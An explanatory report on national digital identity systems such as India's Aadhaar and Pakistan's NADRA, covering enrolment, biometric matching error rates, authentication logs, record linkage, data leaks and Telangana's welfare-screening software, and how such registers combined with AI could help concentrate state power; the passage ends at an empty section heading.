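# National digital identity systems, AI and the concentration of state power

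## What national digital identity systems are and how they could concentrate power

A national digital identity system is a state-run or state-backed system that registers residents and lets them prove electronically who they are. People in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Estonia and many other countries use one to claim welfare, open a bank account or register a telephone. These systems often have a central register, a single database in which one operator holds the identity records of the whole population. Each person in it has a unique identifier, a number that many agencies can use.

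Most people mostly use such a system to get routine services. It also gives a government a fairly reliable way to match a record in any office to a living person. Critics fear that rulers who link those records and use capable AI to analyse them could become very hard to remove from power. Whether that fear is sound depends a good deal on what the registers contain and who can search them.

### What a register holds, and two ways to search it

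The largest register belongs to India's Aadhaar system. The *Aadhaar Act 2016* defines it as a central database of every Aadhaar number, along with the holder's demographic details (name, date of birth, address) and biometrics (photograph, fingerprints, iris scans). The Act excludes race, religion, caste, tribe, ethnicity, language, income, medical history and records of benefits from the demographic details. The number itself is twelve random digits and reveals nothing about the holder. Pakistan's number, by contrast, reveals the holder's sex, according to Larkin and DiResta's comparison of seven countries, *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (2025).

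India's register holds little information about each person, but tax returns and hospital records can contain what it leaves out, and the identity number can link them. The system also generates a history of its use, because each identity check creates what the law calls an "authentication record", which covers the time of the check, the agency that requested it and the response.

Those checks are a form of authentication, or one-to-one matching, which compares a person with a single stored record to confirm that they are who they say they are. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches many records to find out who an unknown person is. NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives unlocking a smartphone as an everyday example of one-to-one matching. Its example of one-to-many matching is an airport boarding gate, where software compares a traveller's face with stored photographs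 of everyone on the flight.

The two are harder to keep apart in a working system than on paper. Before issuing a number, an operator usually compares the applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already in the register to prevent duplicate registrations. This check is an identification search across a whole country, and more than 130 countries run one, according to the World Bank's *About This Primer*, an introduction to biometrics in identity systems. The check usually involves fingerprints and irises, which are hard to collect from a passer-by. But many registers also hold faces, which a cheap camera can capture at a distance without the person knowing. In countries with such registers, the law and the access rules may be the main barrier to using the enrolment system to identify people in a crowd.

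### Aadhaar and NADRA

The Unique Identification Authority of India, or UIDAI, operates Aadhaar. UIDAI traces the project to a 2006 plan to number families below the poverty line. The government set up the authority in January 2009 as an office of its Planning Commission, and a resident of Nandurbar, in Maharashtra, received the first number in September 2010. UIDAI then enrolled people for almost six years before it became a statutory body in July 2016. The Ministry of Electronics & IT reported in *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) that Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders and had completed more than 170 billion authentications by March 2026. UIDAI had already generated about 1.43 billion numbers by September 2025, and deaths and cancellations presumably explain most of the gap.

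The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) runs Pakistan's identity system. Pakistan's president created it by decree on 10 March 2000, through *The National Database and Registration Authority Ordinance, 2000*, while both houses of parliament were suspended after the October 1999 coup. The decree listed "interfacing of databases" among the authority's purposes, whereas India's parliament described its own law as a means of delivering subsidies and services to the right people. The difference matters for any charge of function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond those for which a government set it up, because Pakistan planned to join databases from the start.

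Pakistan's national registration authority, NADRA, had registered 227 million citizens by January 2026, nearly 97 percent of the population, according to Zulfiqar (2026), in *NADRA achieves 97% national coverage as annual report highlights expanding registration network*. Coverage among adults had reached 98.3 percent. NADRA held 170 million facial images, 1.64 billion fingerprints and only 7 million iris scans, and it carried out 465 million biometric checks in 2025. The remaining gap in registration is mainly among women, in low-income districts and in areas without working birth registration, according to *NADRA launches Time-Bound Facility to close remaining gap in national identity registration*, published by APP, the state news agency.

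### Why governments build them

Governments usually justify digital identity systems first as a way to prevent fraud. UIDAI, the agency behind India's Aadhaar system, aimed to produce a number "robust enough to eliminate duplicate and fake identities", because the state loses welfare money when one person holds two ration cards or a card is in the name of someone who does not exist. *Human-Centric Digital Identity* (Garber and Haine, 2023), a guide for officials from the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, credits Aadhaar with saving the state 2 trillion rupees (about $24 billion) over nine years. Figures like this may overstate the fraud prevented, because removing a claimant saves money even when the claimant was genuine.

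Garber and Haine cite a World Bank estimate that at least 800 million to 1 billion people have no legal identification. Without it, they may struggle to enrol in a school, see a doctor or open a bank account. The United Nations has set a target of providing it to all of them by 2030.

Payments are the third reason, and in India perhaps the one with the widest reach. More than 3,100 benefit-transfer schemes and over 360 public services use Aadhaar, according to Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*. UNDP's *From Registration to Trust* (2026), an admiring essay about NADRA from the UN's development agency, gives the example of a family after a flood. Instead of proving its identity, household and location to every department in turn, the family would prove them once, with consent, and then receive aid. This is attractive, but it relies on an ability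 that worries critics, because a state that can find a family to help it can also find it for other reasons.

### Three basic designs

In the most centralised design, agencies query the register every time someone uses their identity. In India, an office checking someone's identity sends the person's number to UIDAI with a fingerprint, an iris scan, a face image, a one-time code or demographic details. UIDAI's system compares these with the stored record and returns a yes, a no or some identity information, but never the fingerprints or iris scans. Because each check passes through the operator, the government can see where people use their identities, as Garber and Haine point out. It can also have the system reject a person's check.

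Estonia's agencies instead keep separate databases and exchange messages over a network called X-Road. GovInsider's *Estonia's X-Road* traces this to 1991, when the newly independent state told each ministry to develop its own systems. Each ministry still manages access to its own data. The network now carries about 21 million requests a day among 1,083 organisations, according to the software company Nortal's count from public logs in *What is X-Road?*. Agencies can still join records quickly. A police background check on a car used to take three officers 20 minutes, and with X-Road it takes one officer two seconds, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. Police can query the health system and the tax authority, among other sources, according to e-Estonia's *X-road*. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the network is "a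 state-controlled environment" whose controllers do not go into the data but do control how it is exchanged. However, Estonians can use an online tool to see who looked at their data, when and why, which Larkin and DiResta found nowhere else among their seven countries.

A digital wallet is an app that holds signed credentials on a person's own device and shows them without querying a central register. For example, a licensing office signs a digital driving licence, the phone presents it, and whoever needs to see it checks the signature. How much the issuer can still trace depends on the cryptography. The European Union is attempting this on a large scale, with a wallet for identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, but it has very little track record so far. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital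 wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official expected practically every country to miss it, with a launch likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

Even with an EU wallet, state registers will still supply the information that confirms what the holder is entitled to. Garber and Haine refuse to rank designs from centralised to decentralised because every design leaves large stores of identity data with issuers, and often with the organisations that check credentials.

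### From a register to a hold on power

These systems make a population "legible", the standard term from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for a society that officials can read from the centre. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land maps let a capital tax and conscript people in villages that only locals had understood. A register with one number per resident makes a population about as legible as any has ever been. But Scott thought legibility led to disaster only when there were also planners with sweeping ambitions, a state willing to use force and a civil society too weak to resist.

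The argument about identity systems and AI also needs more than a list of names. To use them against its opponents, a state must:

1. know who people are;
2. join what it knows about them;
3. pick out the people it cares about;
4. act against them cheaply;
5. find staff willing to do all this.

An identity system gives a state most of what it needs to know who people are. It also does much of the work of linking their records, provided agencies write the unique identifier into their own databases, a step called seeding. It makes some kinds of action easier too. Where a pension or a telephone line depends on authentication, an official can cut someone off by changing one entry, without sending the police. But it barely helps the state pick out people of interest, because a list of 227 million names does not show who is organising a strike.

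AI might fill that gap by reading messages, scoring households or finding one face in hours of video. It might also link records that have no ID number in common, by matching misspelt names and old addresses that a simple search would miss. Its effect on staffing could matter more. East Germany's secret police worked largely from paper index cards and had about 90,000 full-time employees by 1989. Any of them could leak, stall or refuse, and the regime still fell. If software did most of that work, a ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

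States hunted their opponents long before they had digital identity systems or AI. The questions to test are therefore how much easier and more reliable the two technologies together make this, and at which step in the chain something has stopped it.

Power concentration here means that control over the state passes to fewer people, with fewer others able to check them. Entrenchment means that those in power have become much harder to remove by votes, courts, protest or defection. Many bad outcomes involve neither. Larkin and DiResta recount that the Aadhaar and passport numbers of about 815 million Indians leaked onto the dark web in October 2023. This was an enormous loss of privacy, but it did not strengthen any faction's hold on office in Delhi. Greater state capacity is also distinct from both. Estonian police can check a car in two seconds, but voters can still dismiss the government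 that commands them. The danger arises if officials use such capacity to undermine the means of removing them, for instance by striking opponents off the electoral roll or working out which judge's family to threaten.

### Three views of where the danger lies

One view is that a system's design determines the risk. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Canadian parliamentarians that centralisation lends itself to surveillance and tracking and that Estonia's decentralised model is superior (openparliament.ca). *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks* (Naghmouchi, Laurent et al., 2023) goes further and favours credentials that users create, store and control themselves, because these are the hardest to link across services.

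Tariq Malik, who used to run NADRA and now advises the World Bank, emphasizes institutions. "DPI [digital public infrastructure] doesn't just digitize the state — it redistributes power within it," he told a 2026 conference, according to Biometric Update's *Governance can keep DPI working for people*. He wants judicial oversight and an identity authority "that no single politician can appoint, capture, or militarize", though his safeguards also include a design requirement, a mandatory federated architecture.

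Others hold that any universal register is dangerous, whoever builds it and whatever law governs it, because a later government can repeal the safeguards and keep the list. NO2ID, a British campaign that began in 2004 against a planned identity card, objected mainly to the database behind the card. Garber and Haine give historical examples of the danger, including the Third Reich's data collection and Myanmar's use of identity cards against the Rohingya, but they conclude only that designers must plan for a change of regime. Sweden is a difficulty for the stronger view, because it has numbered its residents since 1947 and its voters still turn governments out.

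## How Aadhaar and NADRA enrol people and confirm who they are

Aadhaar enrolment starts on a laptop at a permanent centre or a temporary camp. State governments and other registrars hire agencies to enrol people, and UIDAI supplies the software. *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014), UIDAI's own account of the system's design, describes the steps that follow.

### From packet to number

The operator types in the applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address, then scans ten fingerprints, both irises and the face. A second screen faces the applicant, who can point out mistakes. The operator signs the file with their own biometrics, and a supervisor also signs in cases such as missing fingers. The resulting "packet" of 3 to 5 megabytes contains the applicant's details and data about the enrolment, such as who did it, where and when, and how many times the operator had to capture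 a fingerprint. The software encrypts the packet before saving it, so someone who steals the laptop cannot read it.

Software can't do much about bad fingerprints. UIDAI acknowledged to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that operators could force the system to accept poor-quality biometrics after four failed attempts, according to the auditor's report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021). UIDAI said it did not want to turn people away. But a poor print at enrolment makes later checks more likely to fail.

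At the data centre, UIDAI's server checks the packet for viruses and tampering, decrypts it, and confirms that the operator is certified and the address matches the postcode. Human reviewers examine doubtful packets, and check more closely the work of operators who are new or have a poor record. The server then looks for duplicates in two stages. It first runs a loose search on names and other details, and compares biometrics only with those of people whose details are similar. This step takes little computing and catches the many people who enrol twice because their letter is late. The server then checks everyone else against the whole register.

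Three matching engines from three companies share the work of finding duplicates. UIDAI pays the companies by results and sends more cases to whichever engine is performing best. If one engine reports a duplicate, another checks the same case, and UIDAI regularly tests the engines with known duplicates. Software rejects the clear duplicates. Staff review the borderline cases and need a supervisor's approval to overrule the software. The companies may keep templates (numerical summaries of a fingerprint or iris) but not the source images, according to Privacy International's *ID systems analysed*.

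Each approved applicant receives a number made up of eleven random digits and a twelfth calculated from them to catch typing errors. UIDAI stores the new record and the templates for later authentication in its Central Identities Data Repository (CIDR). The original packet, including the raw images, goes into a separate archive. UIDAI specified that this archive should keep every packet "forever", stay disconnected from the working systems and be opened only with approval. The Comptroller and Auditor General found that UIDAI was also keeping rejected packets and had no policy for removing anything.

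The archive of raw images matters if the regime changes, because a later government could build better face search without photographing anyone again. Templates may only work with a particular company's engine, but any future software could read the raw images.

Some people are enrolled in Aadhaar without a biometric check. By March 2019, UIDAI had issued about 115 million numbers to children under five, whose records hold a photograph and a link to a parent's number but no fingerprints or iris scans. It had issued about 569,000 more to people with no usable biometrics.

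### How often the duplicate check gets it wrong

Suppose a register holds *N* people, and *f* is the chance that the software wrongly matches the biometrics of two different people. A new applicant avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons are correct, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)^*N*. So the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *Nf* when *Nf* is small.

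With 1.4 billion people enrolled, keeping false hits to one per 1,000 applicants requires a false match rate per comparison (*f*) of about 0.001 ÷ 1.4 billion, or 7 in 10 trillion. A UIDAI committee expected ten fingerprints and a face photo to give only about 95 percent accuracy at India's scale, so UIDAI added iris scans.

At the end of 2011, with 84 million people enrolled, UIDAI measured a false-hit rate of 0.057 percent. At a million enrolments a day, that meant staff had about 570 cases a day to review, according to UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*. Dividing 0.057 percent by 84 million gives an *f* of about 7 in a trillion. This is very good, but about ten times too high to meet the one-in-1,000 target with 1.4 billion people enrolled.

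Hans Verghese Mathews, of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, used the same measurement to project the errors at full enrolment. His paper *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016), published in *Economic and Political Weekly*, estimated that in a population of 1.2 billion, 1 in 121 people would have biometrics that the system could not tell from someone else's. His follow-up, *A request for specifics* (2016), gives slightly lower figures. The table below combines these lower figures with the simple *Nf* estimate for the next applicant.

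| People enrolled | Next applicant's chance of a false hit | Expected false hits so far | People who match someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion | 0.69% | 3.4 million | 1 in 147 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.82% | 4.9 million | 1 in 123 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.96% | 6.7 million | 1 in 105 |

The ratio in the last column counts both people in each false match, so the share of applicants flagged during enrolment is about half as large, or roughly 1 in 210 at 1.4 billion enrolments. Even Mathews's colleague Sunil Abraham misread the ratio when he wrote that the system would reject one person in 146 by the time a billion had enrolled. UIDAI also treated it as a share of enrolments in its reply.

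UIDAI's *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) accused Mathews of "serious mathematical errors" and denied that the problem existed. It argued mainly that nobody can extrapolate reliably from a single measurement, especially for a system that combines fingerprints and irises, and that staff review false hits, so no genuine applicant loses a number because of one. Prakash (2016), another member of the Centre, pointed out that UIDAI's own accuracy report had described the false-hit rate as growing "linearly with the database size". That report also predicted that the rate would be manageable at full enrolment, but gave no figure.

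I think... 

Mathews has the stronger mathematical argument. The estimate *Nf* is an upper limit even if errors cluster, for instance among manual labourers with worn fingerprints. His projection could still be wrong if *f* changed. Better software or cleaner images would lower *f*, and careless enrolment would raise it. UIDAI could have settled the matter by publishing a newer measurement of *f*.

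By March 2019, according to the state auditor, UIDAI had issued about 1.11 billion numbers after an automatic duplicate check and another 8.9 million after a manual one, which it used when the engines had rejected an applicant. Mathews's method predicts about 4.1 million false hits at 1.1 billion people, while the early rate of 0.057 percent, had it stayed flat, would have produced only about 640,000. The comparison is rough because some of the 8.9 million may have had poor images rather than a false match. But manual review clearly grew far beyond its early level, as Mathews expected. The figures also support UIDAI's point about operations, since these people did eventually get their numbers, though they leave out any genuine applicants whom the reviewers wrongly refused.

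The check also misses real duplicates. UIDAI put the miss rate at 0.035 percent and expected to issue "only a few thousand" duplicate numbers nationwide. By November 2019 it had cancelled about 475,000, which the Comptroller and Auditor General calculated as roughly 145 for every day since 2010. This is still a tiny share of the numbers issued, and some of the duplicates may have come from enrolments without biometrics.

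The same arithmetic applies when an official searches the register for an unknown person. Good scans of ten fingers and two irises still produce millions of false matches at India's scale. A single face image from a street camera would probably be much less reliable, unless the official could narrow the search by city, age or some other detail.

### One authentication, step by step

Suppose a woman goes to collect subsidised grain at a ration shop. She gives her Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a reader, and the following happens, according to Pali, Krishania and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar & Security Issues*, and UIDAI's design paper:

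1. The reader encrypts the fingerprint so that only UIDAI can open it.
2. The shop's device sends the request to the server of the requesting agency, which adds its licence key and digital signature.
3. A licensed intermediary, called an authentication service agency, passes the request to the CIDR over a dedicated line.
4. UIDAI's server checks the licences, decrypts the fingerprint, looks for signs of fraud and compares the print with the template for that one number.
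5. The server saves a signed record of the request and the result, and returns a yes or a no.

The shop then gives her the grain, or may turn her away if the answer is no. Some agencies are also licensed to use "e-KYC" (electronic know-your-customer), which returns a person's name, address and photograph after they authenticate. By March 2021, UIDAI had processed more than 54 billion authentications and over 9 billion e-KYC requests through 22 intermediaries.

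The requesting agency can log the most about a visit, because it knows what the woman came for, where she was and what she received. The intermediary can log which agency sent a request, when, and the answer, but it cannot read the fingerprint. UIDAI gets less information about each visit but has a record from every agency. In UIDAI's words, the system "only knows that resident is authenticated by this agency at this time". UIDAI does not learn whether she deposited money or drew a pension. It also told the auditor that it receives no location data.

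### What the log can reveal

Despite these limits, UIDAI's records can help reveal why and where a check took place. The name of an agency can reveal the purpose of a visit, for instance if the agency is a cancer hospital or a pension fund. Requests also carry codes that identify the device, and a device's identifier should stay the same throughout its life, according to a 2017 discussion among developers, *Registered Devices 2.0 and Auth API 2.0*. A device on a ration-shop counter rarely moves, so anyone with both UIDAI's log and an agency's list of its devices could work out where many of the checks took place.

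Gaire, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsensing and privacy in smart city applications*, note that times and places can reveal a person's home, workplace, commute and habits. A year of one man's Aadhaar checks could reveal similar details, even if the records showed only the agency, device and time. Two checks each weekday on an employer's attendance machine would show his workplace and hours, and monthly checks at a ration shop would show his neighbourhood. Four checks at one hospital in March would suggest an illness, and a check for a new SIM card the day after a protest might interest the police. If the ration-shop checks stopped and then resumed in another state, he would probably have moved.

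Most people's logs contain fewer entries than this. *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports from a speech by UIDAI's chairperson, Neelkanth Mishra, that Aadhaar now handles about 100 million authentications a day, up from 70 million. That averages about one check every 13 days for each of its 1.34 billion holders. A mobile network collects far more about its customers in an afternoon. But UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million checks a day, or about one per person every five days, and its log records checks by banks, employers and welfare offices under a single identity. Indian rules limit how long UIDAI can keep these records, but a few months of them would be enough for most of the inferences above.

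The operator of a central database can alter its records as well as watch and block checks, as Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*. UIDAI's own paper describes the blocking power as a defence against fraud, because any authentication with a number UIDAI has cancelled fails immediately.

### Faces and AI agents

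Fingerprints have been a weak point from the start. UIDAI told the auditor that about 70 to 72 percent of fingerprint authentications succeeded in 2016–17, and 74 to 76 percent in 2019–20. A second attempt often works, but these success rates are low for people whose pensions depend on a match. Iris scanners work better for people with worn fingerprints but cost more, while face checks need only a phone camera.

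The consultancy MicroSave (2024) dates face authentication to 2018, although UIDAI still described it as a trial in October 2020. By 2024 people were using it for more than 55 million transactions a month. That was a small share of the total, since Aadhaar was already handling 1.8 billion transactions a month in late 2022, mostly with fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Fingerprint biometrics most common among 1.8 billion monthly Aadhaar transactions*. MicroSave puts the accuracy of face authentication at 84 percent, higher than for fingerprints or irises, and considers it especially useful for elderly and disabled people.

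That share will probably grow. In September 2026 UIDAI released a software kit that lets companies build face authentication into their own apps, so users can complete the check without switching apps (Macdonald, 2026, *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox*). This convenience also gives many more companies a reason to ask for a check. Each face authentication is still a one-to-one comparison. But as people get used to showing their faces to the system, UIDAI gains practice at matching ordinary phone pictures against its register, which is most of the skill it would need to identify strangers.

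Looking about three years ahead, Mishra told the Mumbai conference that "instead of humans trying to authenticate, they may delegate it to" AI agents. He did not propose a design. Jitendra Gupta of the finance app Jupiter suggested giving each agent a narrow permission, so that one could prove only its owner's age and another could share only an address and photograph with a hotel.

When someone presses a finger on a reader, a yes from the identity system is fairly good evidence that they are there. If a software agent made the request for them, a yes would show only that they had once given a program permission, and a stolen or badly written permission could be used many times before they noticed. Agents could also make checks far more frequent, since nobody would have to stop and hold up a phone. The log would then contain more information about what people do, but it would be less reliable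 evidence of where they are.

### NADRA's family tree and its new card

In Pakistan, NADRA links each person's record to those of their parents, spouse and children, and an applicant usually proves who they are partly through a relative who already has a card. Aadhaar mostly lacks these features, although it links a young child to a parent, and some people enrol through the head of their family.

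The family tree is itself a check against fraud, because an impostor has to find a place in a real family, whose members may notice. In a national re-verification drive in 2016, NADRA let the head of a family get a list of registered relatives by text message and report strangers. But the family tree also lets an official with access find a person's whole family in a single search. In India, someone looking for a dissident's brother would need records other than Aadhaar. Because NADRA links relatives' records, a question about one person's nationality can also put their relatives' cards at risk.

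The card is hard to live without. Since 2015, after the massacre at an army-run school in Peshawar, Pakistan has required mobile customers to confirm their SIM cards with a fingerprint check against NADRA's register. Banks also require the card to open an ordinary account. Yet NADRA ran 465 million biometric checks in 2025, only about two per registered citizen, compared with about 27 a year at Aadhaar's current rate. NADRA's log therefore holds far fewer checks per person than UIDAI's, although its register holds more information about each person's family.

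In August 2026, NADRA began replacing its cards with a version that has printed QR codes and no chip. The Express Tribune's *NADRA introduces chipless National Identity Card with secure QR code* (2026) describes a locally made card that any smartphone can read through the PakID app. The code contains the holder's photograph and personal details, and the card shows a family number. NADRA is giving reading software to banks, telephone companies, hospitals, railways and the police. The standard card changed first, other national identity cards will follow from January 2027, and existing cards remain valid until they expire.

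NADRA's explanation is that few organisations ever had the equipment to read the chips. Tariq Malik, its former head, doubts this. In *Pakistan's ID Card Just Lost Its Chip* (The Friday Times, 2026), he points out that banks used chip cards for years and the army had its own biometric cards. He thinks the system lacked the rules and business model that would have let every service use the same card.

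The change also affects surveillance. The chip on the 2012 card could compare a fingerprint with a copy stored on the card, so a bank could, in principle, confirm a customer's identity without the biometrics leaving the card or NADRA learning of the visit. With a printed code, staff can still look at the photograph, but any biometric check has to go through NADRA, which can record it. The code also makes it easier for each organisation to copy a customer's details into its own computers. This saves typing and prevents errors, but it leaves more copies of the data that could be stolen.

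### Leaks and insider sales

Most of the best-known Aadhaar leaks came from the many organisations connected to the CIDR, and none involved copying biometrics out of the CIDR itself. In 2017, researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society found that four government websites had exposed an estimated 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers, many alongside bank details. The sites belonged to pension, rural employment and insurance programmes, whose officials had published lists of beneficiaries. The leak of 815 million people's details in 2023 probably also came from outside UIDAI. Indian press reports at the time traced the data to the country's medical research council, which had collected Covid test records.

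Companies connected to Aadhaar can also misuse biometrics. In 2017, UIDAI complained to the police that firms in the authentication system had stored a fingerprint and reused it in hundreds of transactions. Fingerprint readers that encrypt the print when they capture it make this much harder. But UIDAI's supervision was weak. As of October 2020, it had not independently verified the equipment and technical claims of any organisation applying to use its authentication service. The full audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2021) also criticised UIDAI for failing to ensure that client systems storing biometric data were audited.

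In January 2018, Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees (about $8) for a login that let her enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. Mayrhofer and colleagues cite this as unrestricted access to more than a billion entries. A buyer could look up any of those entries, but there is no sign that anyone downloaded the whole register. UIDAI denied any breach, said the biometrics were safe, and blamed misuse of a search tool meant for officials who handled complaints. Still, the information came from central records, and the seller did not have to break the encryption around them.

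In Pakistan's largest known case, a government investigation team reported in March 2024 that the data of 2.7 million citizens had leaked from NADRA between 2019 and 2023. The team implicated NADRA offices in Karachi, Multan and Peshawar, and found evidence that some of the data had reached buyers abroad. Encrypting data on its way to a data centre does little against this kind of theft, because the staff who sell records are often allowed to open them.

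## How a shared number joins separate government records

An identity record reveals little about a person until someone connects it to other files. Statisticians use the term "record linkage" for deciding which entries in different databases concern the same person. Governments did this long before digital identity systems, using names, birth dates and addresses. But different people can share a name, and clerks may spell the same name differently. Amnesty International (2024) gives an example in a technical study of one Indian system, where "N Radha Murali Krishna" might appear as "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another office's files.

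### Matching people by name

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the standard method for matching records in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field, such as name or birth date. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Misspellings and house moves keep it below 1. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

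If two records agree on a field, that field adds log2(*m*/*u*) points to the pair's score. If they disagree, it adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records describe the same person.

Suppose a welfare office checks a claimant against a registry of 10 million car owners, with these made-up but plausible values:

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | Points added |
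|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.1 |
| Common name | 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 6.5 |
| Birth date | 0.9 | 1 in 20,000 | 14.1 |
| District | 0.9 | 1 in 30 | 4.8 |

A claimant with the rare name who matches an entry on all three fields scores 32.0 points. But even for a claimant who certainly owns a car, the chance that any given entry is theirs starts at 1 in 10 million, which subtracts 23.3 points. The remaining points, just under 9, equal odds of about 440 to 1, so the link is almost certainly right. With the common name, only 2.1 points remain, which equals odds of about 4.4 to 1, so nearly one such link in five would be wrong.

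Matches are less reliable when most claimants are too poor to own a car, because a larger share of the matches are coincidences. If only one claimant in 20 owns a car, a full match is wrong about 80 percent of the time for the common name and about 4 percent of the time for the rare name. If the car registry has no birth dates, about 3,300 owners will share the claimant's common name and district by chance.

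The method also assumes that the fields are independent. Two brothers may share a surname, an address and a father's name. Simple software would count these as three separate pieces of evidence, even though all three match because the brothers belong to one family.

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for match scores. The software links pairs of records that score above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. The results depend heavily on where an agency sets these cut-offs and whether it pays for the clerks.

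### Matching people by number

If the welfare office and the car registry have both stored the claimant's Aadhaar number, the same check takes one exact lookup. Different people should never have the same number, so a match on that field outweighs all the others. Nobody has to decide how similar two records must be to count as a match, and the spelling of names no longer matters.

With a shared number, the work of matching people to records happens earlier, during seeding, when an agency adds the number to its own records. Staff can ask each person for the number at the counter, or add numbers in bulk by matching their list of names against a list that already has them. The bulk method brings back the guesswork of name matching and stores the results as if they were certain. If a clerk puts a neighbour's number in a woman's pension file, every later lookup will find the neighbour, and staff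 will see no low match score to alert them.

Pakistan ties each SIM card to a NADRA identity, but the registered holder is not always the caller. Relatives often share a phone, and some SIMs are improperly registered. In July 2026 the telecoms regulator fined all the mobile operators a total of about 740 million rupees ($2.7 million), according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan fast tracks digital identity as Digital Nation Act takes effect*. Investigators had found that some SIMs were activated without genuine consent and that the biometric checks were poorly supervised.

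Linked records may also be out of date. Pakistan updated its register of poor households through door-to-door surveys every five to ten years, which left many families' details badly outdated, as NADRA's former head explains (Malik, 2025, in *Digital ID for Development and Smart Governance*). If a vehicle register still lists a car that a welfare claimant sold in 2019, an exact match will wrongly identify him as its owner.

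### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to build profiles of its more than 30 million residents. Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of "people of interest", according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation. The state tried the software on food subsidies the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

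Samagra Vedika draws on as many as 30 databases, including records of pensions, ration cards, land, vehicles, and electricity and water connections. An Aadhaar number does not show whether its holder is poor enough to qualify for welfare. To find that out, Samagra Vedika appears to match people's records by name, address, birth date, phone number and father's name. Amnesty International inferred this from a presentation that state officials gave to the World Bank. Only names and addresses appear in every database.

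The state had more than 380 million records, which could form about 72 quadrillion pairs. Record-matching software therefore starts by discarding obvious mismatches and grouping similar records. It then scores the pairs within each group and gathers the records that seem to belong to one person.

Samagra Vedika uses the resulting profile to test eligibility. A family cannot have a ration card if it owns a car, runs a business such as a shop or a rice mill, has a member in a regular job, or earns more than a set limit. When the software finds a close enough match between a family and a disqualifying record, it tags the family as ineligible. An official can overrule the tag but has to supply reasons and evidence.

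Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her card in 2016. Officials rejected her renewal in 2021 because the software had mistaken her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the car's owner with help from a charity, and officials accepted that the software was wrong. They then refused her again, wrongly saying that her family earned too much. Another woman, Maher Bee, was excluded because of a car that her family did not own and that her husband, whose leg is paralysed, could not have driven.

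It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, but some cancellations came before the software existed and many were probably correct. The best evidence comes from the field checks of cancelled cards that India's Supreme Court ordered in April 2022 (Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*). The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. By July it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed.

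Al Jazeera's reporters treat 7.5 percent as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection. I doubt it can be treated that way, since families who knew they had been wronged were more likely to apply, and some may have become eligible only after losing their cards. The figure could also be too low, because many families may never have heard about the recheck, and officials who had trusted the software the first time may have done so again. Still, the approvals make it likely that thousands of families wrongly lost subsidised food, some of them for years.

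Jayesh Ranjan, the head of the state's IT department, told Al Jazeera that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption". He also said that departments had found "very high levels of accuracy" in the new system. His concern about corruption is fair, because a local official who decides who is poor can also demand a bribe. But the state has published nothing that would let anyone test the claim about accuracy. It refused a request for the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much.

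Amnesty also points to the incentives. A looser cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people, and a state that has paid for the software needs to show savings. Wrongful cancellations count as savings unless someone successfully appeals.

Despite the controversy, Telangana was still using the system in January 2024 to issue new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), and Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and other parts of India have set up similar schemes.

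This case is awkward for critics of shared numbers, because the software would probably never have confused Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali if the car registry had held correct Aadhaar numbers. Fewer families would have gone without rice, but the police, the system's first customers, would also have had much more reliable profiles of everyone in the state.

### Pakistan's national data exchange

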